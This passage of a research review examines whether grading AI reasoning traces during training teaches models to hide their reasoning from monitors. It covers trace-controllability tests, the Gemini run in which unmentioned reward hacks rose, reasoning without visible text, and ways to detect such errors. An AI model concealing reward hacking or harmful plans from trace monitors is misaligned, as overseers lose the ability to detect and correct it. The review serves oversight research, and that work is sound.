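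In this scenario, a monitor could probably still catch the model doing something harmful, since the model would write about the action while planning it. But the developer would lose an early warning that the model had bad goals. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed evidence of bad goals at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff said they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

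The review also considers a grader that reacts weakly to many traces, for example by moving its score one point on a ten-point scale in 1% of cases. The reviewer expects that the monitorability score would probably reveal any dangerous damage from this. The reviewer suggests that OpenAI publish a more sensitive measure, which is the average difference between the rewards given with and without the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

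### A small share of a very large run

In the reviewer's example, the share of all trajectories that would teach the model to hide its goals is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.)

Even such a small share could matter if there were enough trajectories. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have contained ten trillion tokens. If the average trajectory had 10,000 tokens, there would be a billion trajectories, and 15,000 of them would contain a disclosure that the grader penalised. That could be enough to remove a habit that the model does not need, because every penalty would discourage the same kind of sentence and there might be no reward that encourages it.

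The review gives a rule of thumb for weak effects. If the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else combined, training on N trajectories changes the traces about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories in which the reward depends only on the trace. This follows from the simplest form of policy-gradient training with small steps, where changes add up in proportion to the reward differences. The reviewer knows of no research that strongly contradicts it.

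Some training methods could make a weak effect stronger than the rule predicts. Suppose eight responses to one prompt are equally good, but one mentions a bad goal and loses 0.1 points for it. Its advantage is −0.0875. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO formula does, the advantage becomes −2.65, and a smaller penalty would give the same result. This matters only if OpenAI's training rescales rewards similarly.

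Other evidence suggests that too few traces were graded by accident to have much effect. OpenAI ran several experiments in which it graded traces on purpose, and the amounts of training it tried did not produce the changes it looked for, such as more confident reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Unless the experiments were enormous, the real number of affected trajectories was therefore probably well below the 15 million (1.5% of a billion) implied by the example. The 1.5% may also apply to only part of the training.

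The reviewer finds this convincing for the properties that OpenAI tested. But a rare admission might disappear faster than a general style of reasoning changes, and the reviewer would like OpenAI to test that directly. The reviewer also suggests that even the tiny share in the review's example might amount to more reinforcement learning than most published studies of obfuscation used. That comparison is ten times weaker with the correct product, and outsiders cannot check it because the size of OpenAI's training runs is a commercial secret.

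The evidence is also less reassuring to readers who distrust OpenAI. The reviewer thinks the post looks very reasonable if the undisclosed details support it, but would not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

A small experiment at Google gives more cause for concern. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a training run that exposed the traces and was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related words in the traces fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this exposure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

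If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. Given the comparison run, exposing the traces probably caused the concealment. But the excerpt gives neither the size of the run nor the share of episodes with visible traces, so the result does not show whether exposing traces in 1.5% or 8% of episodes is dangerous.

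### How to catch the mistake

A developer can inspect a random sample of what the reward functions and grading models receive. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 samples would probably have caught the 8% error, provided the checker knew that the samples should not contain traces. The table shows how the chance of catching an error depends on the share of samples affected.

| Share affected | Chance that 100 samples include at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
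|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Random checks would therefore be a poor way to find the smaller Opus 4.6 error. Redwood suggests focusing some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. A program could also search every grader's input for traces, which would make rare errors much easier to find.

Redwood's other test is to alter only the trace and see whether the reward changes. In the date-sorting example, a developer could take a response with stored answers and replace "only ten inputs, store them" in its trace with a plan for a real function. The code would stay the same, so any consistent change in the reward would have to come from the trace.

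Language model graders may give the same response different scores, so the developer also needs to score unaltered responses twice. Suppose a grader's scores for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and altering the trace changes the average score by 0.1 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, and it takes about 200 pairs for the effect to equal two standard errors. An effect of 0.01 points would take about 20,000 pairs.

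The choice of alterations also matters, because rewording ordinary traces won't expose a grader that reacts only to talk of seeking power. To detect that reaction, the developer would have to insert the kinds of sentences it most wants the model to remain free to write.

Redwood thinks somebody could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. It speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that none of them graded traces. It is less worried about the damage to these models than about what such errors imply for later ones, because by then AI systems may do much of the development work and people will have less time to check it.

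### Traces inherited from earlier models

A faulty reward can affect later models even after developers fix it, because they often train new models to imitate the outputs of older ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research says OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of previous ones.

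Selecting the transcripts can add further pressure. Anthropic ran some of this data through filters that could read the traces. If a filter removes transcripts in which the model writes down a plan to store the answers, but keeps those in which it stores them without mentioning it, a model trained to imitate the remaining transcripts will learn to store answers without mentioning it. The filter then acts much like a trace penalty, although no reward is involved. A filter that also detects stored answers in the code would avoid this.

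The reviewer thinks that inherited traces and spillover from output rewards could easily matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on that mistake. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood makes a similar guess about Anthropic. He thinks Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning in the trace than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but not mainly because of the accidental grading. Claude models sometimes reason in the output and do not distinguish sharply between the output and the trace, so training that improves the output can also tidy up the trace.

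### Control over the trace

A model can hide something in its trace only if it can control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of this ability. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an existing benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. A model's score, called controllability, is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

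The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them that somebody was monitoring their traces raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small model, OLMo-3-7B, during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

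Some of the effect of length may arise simply because more sentences give the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that follows the instruction in 99% of its sentences has a 90% chance of writing ten sentences without a mistake but only a 13% chance of writing 200 without one.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did much better. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes figures from its system card for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, a range narrow enough to largely remove the effect of length.

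| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from concealing a plan, and OpenAI calls the test a proxy. But greater control over the reasoning trace probably makes accidental grading more dangerous, because the model can more easily satisfy a trace grader by changing only the trace's wording.

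High controllability does not prove that a developer graded the traces. Mowshowitz suggests that accidental grading may explain why earlier Claude models had more control over their reasoning traces than OpenAI's models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any of the newer models he compared it with in October 2026, and that Gemini models generally have more than OpenAI's. Differences in other parts of training could explain either pattern.

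### Reasoning without visible text and the dispute over Astra

A model that can do more of a task without writing anything down gives a monitor less to read, however honest its traces are. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview benefits slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, because each extra token gives it some additional computation. This computation has to happen almost entirely in parallel, and the model still does much better on complex tasks when it can write out a sequence of steps.

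Astra's release in September 2026 started a dispute about why this ability had improved and why traces had become less informative. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the traces or changes in architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* interprets the remark about architecture as referring to recurrent depth.

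A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once before writing the next token. If a 60-layer model ran 20 of its layers three times, it would do the equivalent of 100 layers of computation per token. This weakens the argument that long chains of reasoning must pass through the text. According to Mowshowitz, Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes it has done little damage so far.

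Mowshowitz accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts it explains all of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Astra, without a reasoning trace, could solve mathematics problems that would take a person up to about 30 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability. AISI cautioned that its estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

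He also points out that Astra's control over its traces increased during training, although OpenAI's March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced control. That study's evidence came from a small model trained only on mathematics, and training that rewards following instructions might have the opposite effect. He adds that Astra's training data may have contained many discussions of AI companies monitoring traces. None of this shows that OpenAI graded Astra's traces, but Astra's control over them may have causes other than intelligence.

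In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a more complicated explanation than Korbak's. As proxies for monitorability, it examined a model's ability to reason without a trace and its control over the trace. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a trace, and so did lower perplexity (less uncertainty about the next token) in the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace.

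OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. If lower perplexity reduces monitorability, some of this decline comes from ordinary progress in training, and keeping traces out of the reward will not prevent that part. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without a trace, and asks all frontier developers to publish their figures. The correlation does not show that perplexity is the cause, because other things also improve between generations of models. The finding about model-generated data is easier to act on, since developers choose which earlier outputs to train on.

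The trend may extend beyond OpenAI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models and reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Current policies

OpenAI has committed to putting no direct optimisation pressure on the traces of its frontier reasoning models. It restated this commitment in the March study and promised to report controllability in system cards, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That was one of the models whose traces it had graded by accident, so keeping the commitment depends on the checks that enforce it, which now include the automatic detection system.

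After Astra, OpenAI said preserving monitorability remained a core research goal. In its system card, the company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but, as Gizmodo notes, it does not specify the limit. The company is studying whether it can reverse the increase in controllability, and whether training can encourage informative traces without encouraging concealment.

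OpenAI is also adding other kinds of monitoring. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". By late October, the internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) first probed the monitored model's activations, then used a reviewer model to examine its behaviour, followed by further automated investigation.

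Anthropic's stated policy in April 2026 was not to train against any monitoring of traces or activations. It listed the filtered transcripts and the technical error as exceptions for Mythos Preview. It keeps its training monitors, alignment audits and deployment monitors out of the reward. When one of these reveals a problem, Anthropic looks for the cause, builds a separate test that reproduces the problem, and retrains on different data. The original monitor can still provide a fairly independent check.

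Anthropic relies less on traces than OpenAI does. Its risk report says that reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether the model is attempting something harmful. The report makes the narrower claim that if Mythos Preview leaves a topic out of its trace, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic. Redwood thinks Anthropic's lower reliance on traces is partly why protecting them was not a top priority. It does not regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

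Public reporting would make it easier to compare developers. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked companies to consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. They also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and the European Union's code of practice turns that request into a filing to its AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).
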